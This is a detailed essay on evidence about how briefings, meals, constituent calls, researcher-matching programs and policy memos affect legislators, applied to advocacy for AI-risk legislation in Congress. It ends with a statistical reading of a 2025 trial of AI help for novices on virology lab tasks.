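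Meetings with ordinary members can still help. They can cosponsor bills, and a member with no power over AI today may join a committee that handles it after the next election. Aides also change jobs, and an assistant who learned about loss of control in one office may later draft bills as a committee lawyer. But these benefits take years, and advocates can use them only if they are still doing this work by then.

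Green-Lowe says the Center for AI Policy regularly met legislative directors and committee lawyers, not just junior aides, and that the members whose bills it edited had significant influence over Congress's AI policy. ControlAI reports how many offices it has briefed but not which committees they sit on. A count of meetings with staff of the few committees likely to handle an AI bill would measure either group's reach far better than totals of 406 meetings or 90 offices, and would not disclose anything confidential.

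## Whether a briefing changes what a legislator supports

Advocates who have briefed Congress on AI risk can't say what the same offices would have done without a meeting. The political scientist Adam Zelizer could estimate this for his own briefings in a southern state legislature, because he chose at random which bills to discuss with each legislator. The bills concerned veterans, not AI, but the meetings were much like an advocate's in Washington, each a short private conversation with a handout.

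### Sixteen veterans' bills

Zelizer gained access to the legislature by offering to work for free. As a doctoral student, he proposed to the chief of staff to the state's House speaker that he start a caucus, an informal group of legislators who share an interest. He suggested veterans' affairs or mental health because neither was likely to upset anyone. A veterans' caucus already existed, and it took him on as an unpaid intern for the 2015 session, he recalls in the podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Grossmann, 2022).

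His dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018), describes the experiment. He prepared one-page reports on 16 bills, nearly all the veterans' bills of the session, and briefed 76 of the chamber's 99 members. For each member he drew four of the bills at random and spent about 15 minutes explaining what problems they addressed, how they would change the law and what they would cost. One bill would have exempted military training courses from the credit limit on a state scholarship, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. He told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he left out what lobbyists and other politicians thought of them.

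There are 1,216 pairs of one member and one bill, 304 with a briefing and 912 without. Members cosponsored the bill in 13.5% of the pairs with a briefing and 8.1% of the others. The difference is 5.4 percentage points, or 5.0 after adjusting for how popular each bill is and how readily each member signs. By either estimate, the briefings raised the cosponsorship rate by more than 60% relative to the 8.1% baseline.

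Zelizer needed many bills because legislatures are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 10% to 15% on a single bill, a researcher would need nearly 700 legislators in each group, more than there are in all of Congress.

### What one more cosponsor costs

An effect of 5 percentage points means five more cosponsors for every 100 briefings, or one for every 20. If the effect is 4 points, about what Zelizer found when he repeated the experiment in 2016, each additional cosponsor takes 25 briefings. The 95% confidence interval for the first experiment is wide, from 1.6 to 8.4 points, which means from 63 briefings per additional cosponsor to 12.

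A briefing here means a conversation about one bill. Zelizer covered four bills in each meeting, so he gained about one cosponsor for every five meetings. An advocate promoting a single bill would need 20 meetings to gain one. Zelizer's 304 briefings brought in about 15 signatures, or roughly one per bill. That is a fair result for a month of an intern's time, but it won't get a bill passed.

The briefings worked mainly on members who already tended to support the sponsor's bills, which Zelizer measured by how often each member had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. At the average level of agreement, a briefing raised the rate of cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%. Among members who rarely signed the sponsor's bills, it made hardly any difference. This fits the theory of lobbying as a legislative subsidy fairly well, since the information mostly helped likely allies to act, though many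 of them would not have signed without a briefing.

### A bill with a mistake in it

One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error that turned powerful lobbyists against it, and Zelizer's briefings on the bill were critical. The sponsor later corrected the error and asked for cosponsors during the floor debate, and the bill passed. Of the members who had received no briefing on the bill, 78% cosponsored it and 93% voted for it, compared with 62% and 76% of those who had heard the criticism.

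Only 21 members were in the group that heard the criticism, and Zelizer didn't plan this comparison in advance, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Even so, members probably responded to what he told them, not just to being reminded that a bill existed, because a reminder would have raised support for the flawed bill too. A reminder should also have mattered less for bills that reached the floor, since every member presumably noticed those eventually, but the briefings raised cosponsorship by about the same amount for them as for bills that died in committee (5.8 and 5.2 points).

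The flawed bill was also far more popular than the rest. Excluding that bill, members cosponsored in fewer than 4% of the pairs with no briefing and nearly 10% of the pairs with one. Most of the bills Zelizer explained were ones that very few members would otherwise have cosponsored.

### Whether support spreads to colleagues

Most members of this legislature share an office suite with one or two others from their own party, often friends, and their assistants sit together in a common room. Zelizer had a desk in one of these rooms and noticed that the assistants talked all day, so he suspected that a briefing for one member would also reach that member's suite-mates. In 2016 he briefed members on 16 more bills and then combined the data from the two years.

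A briefing raised a member's own cosponsorship by 4.5 points in the combined data. The member's cosponsorship rose by 3.5 points when only an officemate was briefed, and by 11.8 points when both were. *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) puts the indirect effect, from an officemate's briefing, at 80% of the direct one. Zelizer said about 60% in the 2022 podcast.

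The timing suggests that members ask a colleague only when they have to take a position. Zelizer gave his briefings between the fifth and eighth weeks of a 14-week session. Members who had received them began signing around week eight or nine, and their officemates followed in week ten or later. Officemates' support rose by 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor and by only 0.3 points for bills that died in committee.

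If these estimates are right, each briefing adds about 0.08 cosponsors instead of 0.045, and an advocate needs only 12 or 13 briefings to gain one. An advocate would do better to plan on 20 to 25, because the combined result comes entirely from 2016. Zelizer's supplementary materials for *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2018) show that the effect on officemates was zero in 2015.

Evidence from Congress suggests that legislators listen to colleagues who know the subject. Christian Fong, another guest on Grossmann's podcast, studied members who joined a committee mid-term. Colleagues who regularly cosponsored a new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session. They already agreed on 73% of votes, so four more is a noticeable share of the votes on which they had disagreed. The study was observational, but looking at mid-term appointments separates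 the effect of joining a committee from the effects of an election. By contrast, a study that Zelizer cites used the random assignment of congressional offices and found that neighbors had no significant influence on each other.

Zelizer also tested group discussion. First-term legislators in a bipartisan caucus each named at least two bills they were willing to present, and he drew lots to choose which one they would discuss. In the first year, attendees cosponsored 38% of the other party's bills that were chosen for discussion and 10% of those that weren't. The 28-point gap shrank to about 6 points in his 2022 study, which covered two years. Across all members the effect was about 2 points, small enough to be due to chance, and discussion didn't make a bill more likely to pass. Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs (2023), in *Talking*, reanalyzed the data in several ways and got much the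 same results.

### The same information from an advocate

The 2016 experiment also tested whether it matters who gives the briefing. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports that the experiment randomly assigned 29 legislators to the caucus staffer, who was Zelizer, and 24 to an outside advocate. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature, attended caucus meetings and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. Both men gave the same information in person, on four randomly chosen bills per legislator.

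Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer was assigned to explain to them, 13.5% of those the advocate was assigned to explain and 16.3% of the bills in the control group. Much of the staffer's lead of more than 10 points over the control group was luck, because two bills that nearly everyone liked came up unusually often in the draw for his briefings. Suppose 80% of members sign a popular bill and 5% sign an obscure one, whoever explains it. A staffer who draws the popular bill more often will then have a higher average even if he persuades nobody.

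The remedy is to compare legislators who were due a briefing on a bill with those who were not due one on the same bill. The staffer's effect then falls to 4 points, and the advocate's is close to zero. These are intention-to-treat effects, which count everyone assigned a briefing, whether or not it took place. The staffer met 25 of his 29 legislators, so the effect of a briefing that took place would be nearly 5 points.

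Even the smaller estimate is uncertain. In Zelizer's supplementary materials, the staffer's 2016 effect is 4.4 points, with a standard error of 3.7. A standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, and researchers usually want an effect to be about twice that size before they trust it. The 2016 result is believable mainly because it is so close to the 2015 one. The advocate's effect in the same analysis was 0.7 points, with a standard error of 3.6, so chance could easily explain the gap between the two messengers too.

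The other three experiments took place in a northern state whose legislators are well paid and meet all year. In 2016 and 2017, a private college's lobbyist emailed legislators to ask for a tweet in support of two items in the state budget, and also sent some of them a one-page research report. In 2017 the report also went out by post. In both years, legislators who got the report tweeted slightly less often than those who didn't (1.4% against 2.9%, then 2.4% against 3.4%). In 2018 the president of a college trade association emailed 96 legislators about student aid, and none of them tweeted, nor did any of the 100 legislators he didn't email.

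### Dinners and phone calls

Lobbyists seem to have more success over a meal. Christian Grose and colleagues ran an experiment with a lobbying firm in California, published as *Social Lobbying* (2022). The firm asked a randomly chosen third of the state's legislators to meet at the Capitol and another third to meet in a restaurant, and did not approach the rest. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a policy on social media.

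Support for the policy was over 25 percentage points higher in the restaurant group than in either of the other groups, according to the researchers' account in Good Authority, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*. Camp and colleagues cite a 12-point difference from the same experiment. The larger figure may cover only the legislators who came to a meeting. California has 120 legislators, so each group had about 40, and 12 points is about five people. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Here too, the legislators who responded best already held positions close to the lobbyist's.

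Advocates can't simply copy this in Washington, because congressional gift rules generally stop members and aides from accepting a meal from a lobbyist. State rules are often looser. Capital News Service's *The price of access* (2026) reports that a lobbying firm paid $9,275 in April 2026 for a steakhouse dinner for members of Maryland's two budget committees. The California experiment doesn't show whether the unhurried conversation or the free meal is what matters. If it's the conversation, coffee that everyone pays for themselves might work as well as dinner.

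Calls from voters also have a larger effect than most briefings. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents call randomly chosen Michigan legislators about a bill. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that one or more calls made a legislator 11 to 12 percent more likely to support it. The figure appears to be in percentage points, because the abstract quoted by Washington Monthly gives the effect as about 12 points. A 2020 experiment by Yan, summarized by Camp and colleagues, found some evidence that calls from constituents affected state legislators' support for an interest group's bill, while calls from the group itself had no effect.

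Legislators also respond to polling about their own districts. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals and gave half the legislators the results for their district. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Matsusaka (2025) examined 4,192 state legislators' votes on 33 laws and found that they matched majority opinion in the district 66% of the time, but the legislator's own ideology explained the votes better than constituents' views did.

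Zelizer's briefings deliberately left out this kind of political information. The 5-point effect he found isn't strictly comparable with Bergan and Cole's 12-point effect, because the legislatures and bills differed. Still, an advocate who explains a bill well but tells the aide nothing about voters in the district is probably leaving out something the aide wants to know.

### Endorsements from one party or both

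Advocates often try to show that a proposal has support from both parties. *How do Public Officials Learn About Policy?* (Pereira, 2021) tested whether this helps. In February 2018 a nonprofit called Welcoming America emailed 18,741 county and city officials about a program for including immigrants in local communities. The email quoted praise from officials in Salt Lake County, which had already joined. Both parties there had supported the program, so Pereira could truthfully attribute the quotation to a Republican, a Democrat or both, and he chose among the three versions at random.

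About 38% of officials clicked on a link in the email. Those who saw an endorsement from the other party were 4.1 percentage points less likely to click than those who saw one from their own. Officials were no more likely to click when both parties gave an endorsement than when only the other party did, even in competitive districts, where a moderate position should be worth more.

The sample is much larger than in any of the other experiments, but clicking on a link is a very small step toward supporting a policy. Immigration also divides the parties more than AI risk has so far. The result still gives advocates a reason to lead with a Republican supporter when writing to a Republican office. This doesn't require changing the message, so it is consistent with García Martínez's advice to tell both parties the same thing.

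### Why the staffer may have done better

Camp and colleagues think legislators trusted the staffer more because he was nonpartisan and worked for them. That is plausible, and Pereira's results also suggest that officials judge a proposal partly by who supports it. But the direct comparison involves only two messengers, and the staffer, Zelizer, may just have explained bills better than the advocate did. Distrust of lobbyists also can't be the whole explanation, since the lobbyist in California won support over a meal.

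Another possibility is that the lobbyists came too late. In all four experiments, the bills or budget items were largely settled when the lobbyist made contact. The theory of legislative subsidy predicts more influence earlier, when a friendly office is still writing the bill and needs help. This is a good reason not to conclude from these experiments that lobbying is useless. But timing can't explain the difference between the staffer and the advocate, who discussed the same bills in the same session.

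The experiments with emails and letters also had a poor measure of success. One legislator replied to a lobbyist, "I am on board and talking to our Higher Ed Chair." A college would probably value that conversation more than a tweet, but the experiment counted only tweets. There were also very few tweets. In 2016, legislators who received the research report sent three and those who didn't sent six. These experiments can rule out a large effect on tweeting, but they provide very little evidence about whether the lobbyist influenced the budget.

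There is decent evidence that a briefing from someone inside a legislature wins a few more cosponsors for obscure bills on a popular subject. It is unclear whether the same briefing from an outsider is less effective.

### From veterans' bills to AI risk

ControlAI has briefed more than 90 congressional offices. If all those briefings promoted the same bill and each had the same effect as one of Zelizer's briefings, they would produce about four cosponsors. That estimate is probably too high, because ControlAI's staff are outside advocates, and the only advocate who briefed legislators in person in these experiments had no detectable effect.

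AI is also a harder subject to brief legislators on than veterans' issues. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in Zelizer's state represented veterans, so nobody was likely to contradict him. In Washington, thousands of lobbyists work on AI and related subjects. An aide who is briefed on loss of control may then hear from a developer's lobbyist that the bill's definitions are unworkable. The flawed veterans' bill suggests that specific criticism of a bill's wording can reduce support for it even after the sponsor has fixed the problem. Advocates for AI safety bills therefore have good reason to have engineers check the definitions before seeking cosponsors.

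Zelizer's legislators also had few staff, and he usually spoke to the person who would decide whether to sign, whereas an advocate in Congress usually reaches only an aide. Congress also has committee staff and the Congressional Research Service, so one more briefing may add less than it did in a part-time legislature. But a bill on incident reporting by AI companies is as technical as anything Zelizer explained, and most members have no settled view of it. Information is more likely to affect their support for such a bill than for a ban on superintelligence, on which they will first ask what party leaders and voters think.

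If trust in the messenger matters, advocates should spend more time helping the people Congress already relies on. A committee lawyer or Congressional Research Service analyst who understands how companies test frontier models can explain that testing to many offices without asking for anything in return. A fellow can do the same within one office, though colleagues who know about the argument over Horizon's donors may not see the fellow as neutral. Fong's results are also a reason to start with members of the committees that handle AI, whose regular allies tend to follow them.

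Organized calls from voters are the other promising method, but the Michigan result may not extend to Congress. A state legislator may hear from very few people about a bill, while congressional offices receive large volumes of mail and calls. ControlAI's 195,000 messages to elected officials could have a much smaller effect per message than the few phone calls did in Michigan.

Support won in quiet meetings can also disappear quickly. Zelizer describes how a first-term Democrat presented a bill on child safety seats to the bipartisan caucus and gained a Republican cosponsor. Both chambers passed the bill, with a majority of House Republicans in favor. Then Tea Party activists attacked it as government interference in parenting, and conservative radio joined the attack. Legislators recalled the bill from the governor's desk and killed it, and the Republican withdrew his name. Nobody at the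 caucus meeting had mentioned that activists might object. A Republican aide considering an AI safety bill will want to know early how the White House and the industry are likely to respond. If an advocate can't answer that, any cosponsor they gain may later withdraw.

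## Matching researchers with congressional offices

Zelizer and ControlAI chose in advance what they would explain to legislators. Staff of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a program based at Penn State, instead ask congressional offices what they are working on and then look for researchers who know the subject. The program's team tested it in a randomized trial with 96 congressional offices, but the trial covered child and family policy, not AI.

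### How the program works

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that matches researchers with congressional offices in seven steps. A program employee called a policy associate first asks an aide about the member's goals for the session. The program then recruits researchers who know those subjects, and trains them in how Congress works and how to avoid lobbying. Next, the policy associate asks the office more practical questions about what it needs soon. A few researchers, often including some who have worked in the member's state, meet the aide, and right afterward everyone agrees on who will do what and by when. In the last step, which has no fixed end, the researchers respond to further requests from the office with fact sheets, briefings, testimony or comments on draft bills.

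Most research reaches Congress without an office having asked for it. Someone finishes a report, sends it to a few hundred aides and hopes that one of them needs it. Max Crowley and Taylor Scott, who developed the program, argue in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that sending out research this way has limited effect. They think fellowships work better, but only a handful of scientists a year can leave their jobs for one.

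Matching takes much less of a researcher's time. Scott, Crowley and colleagues (2024) report in *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* that about 30 researchers in a pilot with ten offices spent roughly 288 hours on requests from Congress. The offices made 79 requests, so on average each took three to four hours of researchers' time.

Scott and colleagues' main example is the rewriting of the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act. A policy associate asked aides on the responsible committees what they wanted from the bill. Researchers then wrote a policy brief and spoke at briefings in both chambers. After the briefings, some of the committee aides who had attended invited the researchers to testify before a House subcommittee. A Senate committee then asked them to comment on the evidence behind its proposed text. The House passed a bill in May 2019. Few outside groups that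 meet with aides go on to comment on a committee's draft, but Scott and colleagues don't name a provision that the researchers changed.

### The trial in the 116th Congress

Program staff emailed offices in early 2019 and enrolled 96. They randomly assigned 48 to the matching program and 48 to a control group, according to Inverse's *Scientists want to influence Congress*. The control offices got publicly available resources based on research, but no meetings with researchers.

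In the six months after the program began that April, members in the trial introduced 2,029 bills and resolutions. Of these, 405 were about children and families, and 108 of those contained research language, meaning words that refer to studies, data or methods. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the matched offices than of the control offices introduced at least one such bill. The two groups hadn't differed in the six months before the trial. Because the trial compared offices, an office with one such bill counted the same as an office with five.

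The paper doesn't say whether 23.30% is a difference in percentage points or a relative difference, but it is probably percentage points. About 65% of all the offices introduced a bill with research language, and the published percentages fit a total of 92 offices, so four seem to have dropped out of the analysis. If the groups were about equal in size, a gap of 23 points means that roughly 77% of matched offices introduced such a bill, compared with 54% of the others, a difference of about 11 offices. A relative difference of 23% would be only about six offices, which could easily be luck, but Crowley and Scott say the result was statistically significant.

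Even 11 offices is a small sample. The main text gives no confidence interval, but a rough calculation from these numbers puts the 95% interval at 4 to 42 points. The program probably increased research language, but the increase could be trivial or very large.

The team also surveyed the aides, most of them legislative assistants or in similar jobs. After the program, aides in matched offices rated research as 7% more useful for understanding issues than control aides did (p = 0.04), which is probably about a quarter of a point on the survey's five-point scale. They didn't rate it significantly more useful for shaping policy or defending a position. With three comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in nine. The main text omits how many aides answered the second survey, about six months after the first. If the less enthusiastic aides in matched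 offices skipped that survey, the program would look better than it was.

The 226 researchers in the trial were also randomly assigned, either to the program or to an ordinary course on working with policymakers. Those in the program learned more about the lobbying rules and came to see policy work as more useful to their own research. Their contact with policymakers held roughly steady, while the control group's fell, possibly because some control researchers had signed up hoping to meet Congress and lost interest when they got a course.

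Crowley and Scott designed and oversaw the trial of their own program, and Crowley helped analyze the data. Random assignment and the use of public bills limit how much their hopes could affect the result. According to the trial's registration, as copied by Syfrah (2018), a website that mirrors such records, the people coding the bills would not know which offices were in the program. But the developers also chose which results to emphasize. Research language in bills is one of the 12 primary outcomes in the registration, so they didn't pick it afterward because it looked good. Members' public statements, aides' contact with researchers and the share of each bill's sections that used research were also primary outcomes, but they don't appear in the paper's main results. The registered plan was to cover a year of bills after the program, while the paper covers six months from the program's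 start.

In their 2024 paper, Scott and colleagues write that nobody had previously "experimentally proven" a way to make policymaking better informed. One trial with such a wide interval doesn't prove it either. They also say that matched offices valued scientific evidence over 7% more, but don't mention that this was true for only one of the three uses they asked about.

### What research language measures

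Suppose an office learns that one kind of home visit reduces child abuse and another doesn't. It could write a bill that pays only for the first kind, or it could put "evidence-based" in front of "program" and change nothing else in the bill. The coders would probably have counted both bills, and they also counted bills that called for new studies.

Matched offices were no more likely to introduce a child and family bill, and about 21% fewer of them introduced one without research language. So they seem to have introduced much the same bills as they would have anyway, with more references to research. This is equally consistent with a real improvement in the bills and with a mere change of wording. The finding that the program didn't lead to more bills is also weaker than it sounds, because 92% of all the offices introduced at least one, which left hardly any room for an increase.

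Akerlof and colleagues found that congressional offices mostly use science to support positions they already hold. If the offices in the trial were typical, some of the new references were probably added to win support for the bill. An aide might reasonably want that, but most people wouldn't call it better use of evidence.

Crowley and Scott defend the measure by noting that bills with research language do better. In a review of 30 years of federal bills on behavioral health, those that cited scientific evidence were over three times as likely to become law. In juvenile justice, bills that named a type of study, such as a randomized trial, were 65% more likely to get out of committee. Neither figure shows that the research language helped, because sponsors will have staff put more work into bills they expect to advance, and longer bills are more likely to contain any given phrase.

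The share of bills counted as using evidence also depends heavily on how researchers code them. Issues in Science and Technology reports that 70% of bills used evidence language by 2017, compared with 108 of 405 bills (27%) in the trial. The two figures cover different sets of bills, but a gap that large suggests that the coding standards differed too.

The research team could still find out which reading is right by asking child welfare specialists to judge whether the provisions of each of the 405 bills fit the evidence, without telling them who was in the program. Even a bill that fits the evidence may not pass, or may not work if it does.

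### What observers saw

Guillot-Wright and Oliver (2022), in *Improving the influence of evidence in policy creation*, observed 24 meetings between researchers and aides while the program was running and interviewed 17 people from congressional offices, 23 researchers and five program staff. Scott and colleagues call this study independent. Guillot-Wright and Oliver had no part in running the program, but both are also authors of the trial paper.

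Most participants liked the program. Aides were glad to get paywalled journal articles, and researchers were surprised by how much the aides knew. But many aides found the meetings overwhelming because too many researchers came, and some couldn't tell how the program differed from the Congressional Research Service. One researcher said that most of the people she met didn't want to talk about what she had prepared. Another wondered whether the work "just sort of disappears into the ether of the Hill." Program staff also replaced live training classes with videos, which one staff member said most researchers didn't watch.

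The program is supposed to build lasting relationships between aides and researchers, but Guillot-Wright and Oliver found no evidence that it did. The aides got to know the program's staff instead, because the staff arranged the meetings, sent the emails and passed on the documents. This may suit a busy aide better, since one contact is easier to keep up with than 30. Guillot-Wright and Oliver also found that aides' attitudes toward evidence didn't change, which seems to conflict with the survey, though a quarter of a point on a questionnaire may be too small to notice in conversation.

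### Cost and the Texas version

Crowley, Scott and Fishbein (2018), in *Translating prevention research for evidence-based policymaking*, put the cost of the pilot at $3,510 per office and $444 per request. Scott and colleagues later gave $1,600 per office, but the pilot received 79 requests from ten offices, which at $444 each comes to about $3,510 per office. At that rate, the $130,000 that Horizon pays a fellow for a year would cover about 37 offices, though a fellow works full-time and an office in the program gets a few meetings and some documents.

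If the trial cost as much per office as the pilot and the true effect was 23 percentage points, the cost was about $15,000 for each additional office that introduced a bill with research language. If the true effect was at the bottom of the confidence interval, the cost was more than $80,000.

Public health researchers in Texas adapted the program for their state's 2021 legislative session, as Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*. They invited 68 offices, enrolled 21 and matched them with 45 researchers. This was the first version that the developers didn't oversee, though three people from the original team co-wrote the paper. It shows that others can set up the program, but not that the program works, because there was no control group and the paper reports only surveys from before the matching. The same team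 has also run a trial of emailed fact sheets, a much lighter kind of contact, with state legislators.

### What would have to change for AI risk

Scott and colleagues warn that their 2024 experiments on recruiting researchers aren't meant to generalize to vastly different fields, and AI risk is very different from child welfare. An aide who covers child welfare can usually say what the office needs, but the aides who come to Samuel Hammond about AI often can't. A policy associate would first have to help such an office find a question, and would need to know the subject well enough to suggest some. The ethnography also suggests that the program's staff need to know the subject. If aides come to rely on them rather than on the researchers, a few technically trained staff who stay for years would matter more than a long list of experts.

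Finding researchers without a financial stake would be harder. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that a bill would regulate, and others have received grants or computing time from those companies. Excluding all of them would lose much of the knowledge that offices need. A matching program could instead tell the aide in writing, before the meeting, who employs and funds each researcher and whether they own shares. It could also let company researchers explain how a safety test works but not advise on the definition of a frontier developer, which determines whether their employer has to comply. The same disclosure should cover money from foundations that want Congress to act on AI risk, because somebody will ask about it after the argument over Horizon's donors.

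The rule against lobbying would also exclude some people. Researchers in the program may discuss the evidence behind a bill but may not ask an official to support it. Someone who spends the rest of the week campaigning for a ban on superintelligence could follow that rule exactly and still not seem neutral to the aide.

Experts also disagree about how soon very capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to escape human control. Child welfare researchers can point to tested programs, but researchers can't run a trial of an AI catastrophe. If the program sends only one researcher, the office will hear only one forecast. A neutral summary would give the aide little help in deciding, as is often true of Congressional Research Service reports. Two researchers who disagree could instead write one page together, explaining what each expects, why, and what evidence would change their minds.

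Many questions that come up in drafting a bill don't depend on forecasts about extinction. For example, people who disagree about those forecasts can agree on whether a company can detect a given security breach within 72 hours, because that is a factual matter. A matching program for AI would probably do best to start with questions like this.

Parts of such a service already exist. Horizon and TechCongress find technical people and introduce them to offices, but the placements last months. The Congressional Office of Technology proposed in Takano's bill would borrow scientists and have a two-week deadline, so it would resemble a public version of the Penn State program.

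The organizers of an AI version could test it as Crowley and Scott did, but they would need a different outcome measure. Child and family policy is so broad that almost every office introduced a bill on it within six months. Far fewer offices introduce AI bills, so a trial with 96 offices might produce only a handful of bills to compare. The organizers could also count letters to agencies and questions at hearings, and have engineers grade them without knowing which offices had help.

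## Emails, memos and one-page briefs

Most people who write to Congress never get a meeting, and those who do usually leave a document behind. The aide who receives it may forward it, copy from it or throw it away. Several large experiments have tested what makes legislators and officials pay attention to written material. They took place in state and local government, and only one was about AI.

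### What each document is for

An email is mainly a way to get a reply. Akash Wasil's short email to congressional staff in 2023 got him dozens of meetings. *Effectively Communicating with DC Policymakers*, a guide for people in the AI safety community, advises attaching a policy memo to a meeting request. It claims this makes a meeting much more likely but gives no figures, and Wasil's experience suggests that a short email is enough when the subject is in the news.

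After a meeting, the aide uses a one-page brief to remember the conversation and to tell colleagues about it, so the brief has to make sense to someone who wasn't in the room. Torres's four-page handout begins with who is worried about AI and how fast it is improving, and ends with what Congress could do. That order works in a conversation because the visitor can make the request aloud, but an aide who reads the handout a week later has to get to the end to learn what Torres wants.

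Aides write decision memos to recommend an action to their own member, such as signing a bill or voting against one. TechCongress teaches its fellows that staff use memos to summarize an issue and make a recommendation based on evidence. Outsiders rarely write these memos, but they can supply parts of them. An aide who can spare only an hour will probably paste in a clear paragraph about how companies test their models, and leave out one that needs rewriting.

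Committee staff write a similar memo to the chair when they want to hold a hearing. According to a checklist in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), the memo explains why the committee needs the hearing, what the hearing should cover and lead to, who might testify, how many days it would take, and what the political considerations are. Someone who wants a hearing on loss of control could save the staff a good deal of work by suggesting answers to these questions, starting with the names of witnesses.

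Anyone may draft a bill, but only a member of Congress may introduce it. Oleszek (2014), in *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution*, explains that a bill may go through numerous drafts with the lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel, who keep their communications with offices confidential. An outsider who supplied the first draft may not find out what happened to it until the bill appears. An advocate who brings the text of a bill also needs answers to the questions that Oleszek says sponsors tend to ask: which committee would get it, whether members of both parties would cosponsor it, what it would cost, and whether the Senate needs a matching bill.

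Once a bill has a number, outside groups can write letters supporting it. MIT Communication Lab's *Letter of Support* recommends making the request in the first paragraph and including the bill number, so the aide knows at once what the letter is about.

Committee staff draft questions for members and put them in a briefing book, with biographies of the witnesses and summaries of their testimony. Some Senate committees give each senator five minutes per witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to witness testimony, so a good question is short and hard to answer with a speech. Members can also send witnesses written questions after the hearing, known as questions for the record. Research!America's *Questions for the Record (QFRs)* (2026) notes that the answers become part of the official record, so Congress can cite them later. For a technical subject, a written question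 is often better than a spoken one, because a company's engineers have time to look up the answer and its chief executive can't avoid answering by saying he doesn't have the figures with him.

### How a memo is built

A good memo starts with its conclusion, since a busy reader may not get any further. The MIT Communication Lab's *Policy Memo* puts the most important recommendation at the top. *Memos and Presentations as Tools for Effective Policy Communications*, a textbook chapter, advises writing the introduction as if the audience will read nothing else. The subject line also has to be specific. The chapter replaces "Crime" with "Increasing Car Thefts Raise Public Safety Concerns", and by the same standard "AI safety" is too vague.

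The memo then explains why the member should act now. The best reason is a deadline, such as a markup next week, because the aide can't postpone a markup. Without a deadline, the writer has to show a definite problem. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) tells its students that school overcrowding is only an "issue" until they have measured it and found where it happens. Loss of control is an issue in this sense, whereas a law that lets an AI company wait months before telling the government about a serious security breach would be a problem that a bill could fix.

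Next, the memo should present the evidence, including what the researchers did, how big the effect was and what the study can't show. It then covers what the proposal would cost, who will oppose it and what their best argument is. It ends with a specific request that names who should do what. *Effectively Communicating with DC Policymakers* recommends one proposal per memo and a length of one to three pages, with supporting documents in an appendix. Writing this briefly takes time. AAAS gives semifinalists for its fellowships a week to write a single page, according to *The STPF Application*.

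This advice comes from experience, and none of these guides includes a test of it. The closest thing to a test is an experiment that the People Lab, a research group at Harvard, ran in November 2025 and reported in *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026). The researchers showed 1,713 city and county officials pairs of imaginary programs in housing, criminal justice or employee wellbeing. Each program came with a table of 15 facts, including its results, its cost, how researchers had evaluated it, and whether local politicians supported it. The officials said which program, if either, they would recommend. The researchers varied the facts at random to estimate how much each one influenced the choice.

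Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect than one with no effect. They were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend it if the evidence came from a randomized experiment instead of a focus group, a difference that could be due to chance. Increasing the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2 points. Politics mattered more, with officials 8.9 points more likely to recommend a program in a favorable political climate than in an unfavorable one. They were also 5.7 points more likely to recommend a cheap program than an expensive one.

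So the guides seem to be right that a memo should cover cost and opposition, which research papers usually leave out. Spohn and colleagues used an AI model to classify nearly 16,000 research documents and found that about 88% described the evaluation method, about 30% gave the program's cost, and fewer than 12% mentioned the political context. The aide has to find the missing information unless the person who sends the paper provides it.

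Wording also affected officials' recommendations. In one version of the experiment, a large effect was a fall in the eviction rate from 6% to 4.5%, which can be expressed as half a standard deviation, 1.5 percentage points or 25%. Officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend programs with large effects when the table gave the percentage change than when it gave either of the other two figures. Giving both rates is more honest than giving only the "25%" that an advocate will be tempted to use, because it shows the starting point.

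The officials also rated studies with large effects as more rigorous, even though the methods were the same. A writer therefore can't assume that the reader will discount a weak study. A writer who mentions that a trial was small also needs to explain what follows from that, for example that the trial could have missed a real effect.

These findings may not hold for Congress. Spohn and colleagues emailed more than 227,000 people and 0.7% took part, of whom only about 43 (2.5%) held elected office. Nobody had to spend money or face voters over their choices. But officials who volunteer for a survey about evidence are probably more interested in evidence than those who don't, who may care even less about research methods.

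### A memo on one AI trial

A trial run in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026 is a good test of these rules because its results are easy to overstate in either direction. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group with access to the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to a group with only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

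The trial's results are too uncertain to support the summary an aide in a hurry might write, "AI doesn't help amateurs make viruses". Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

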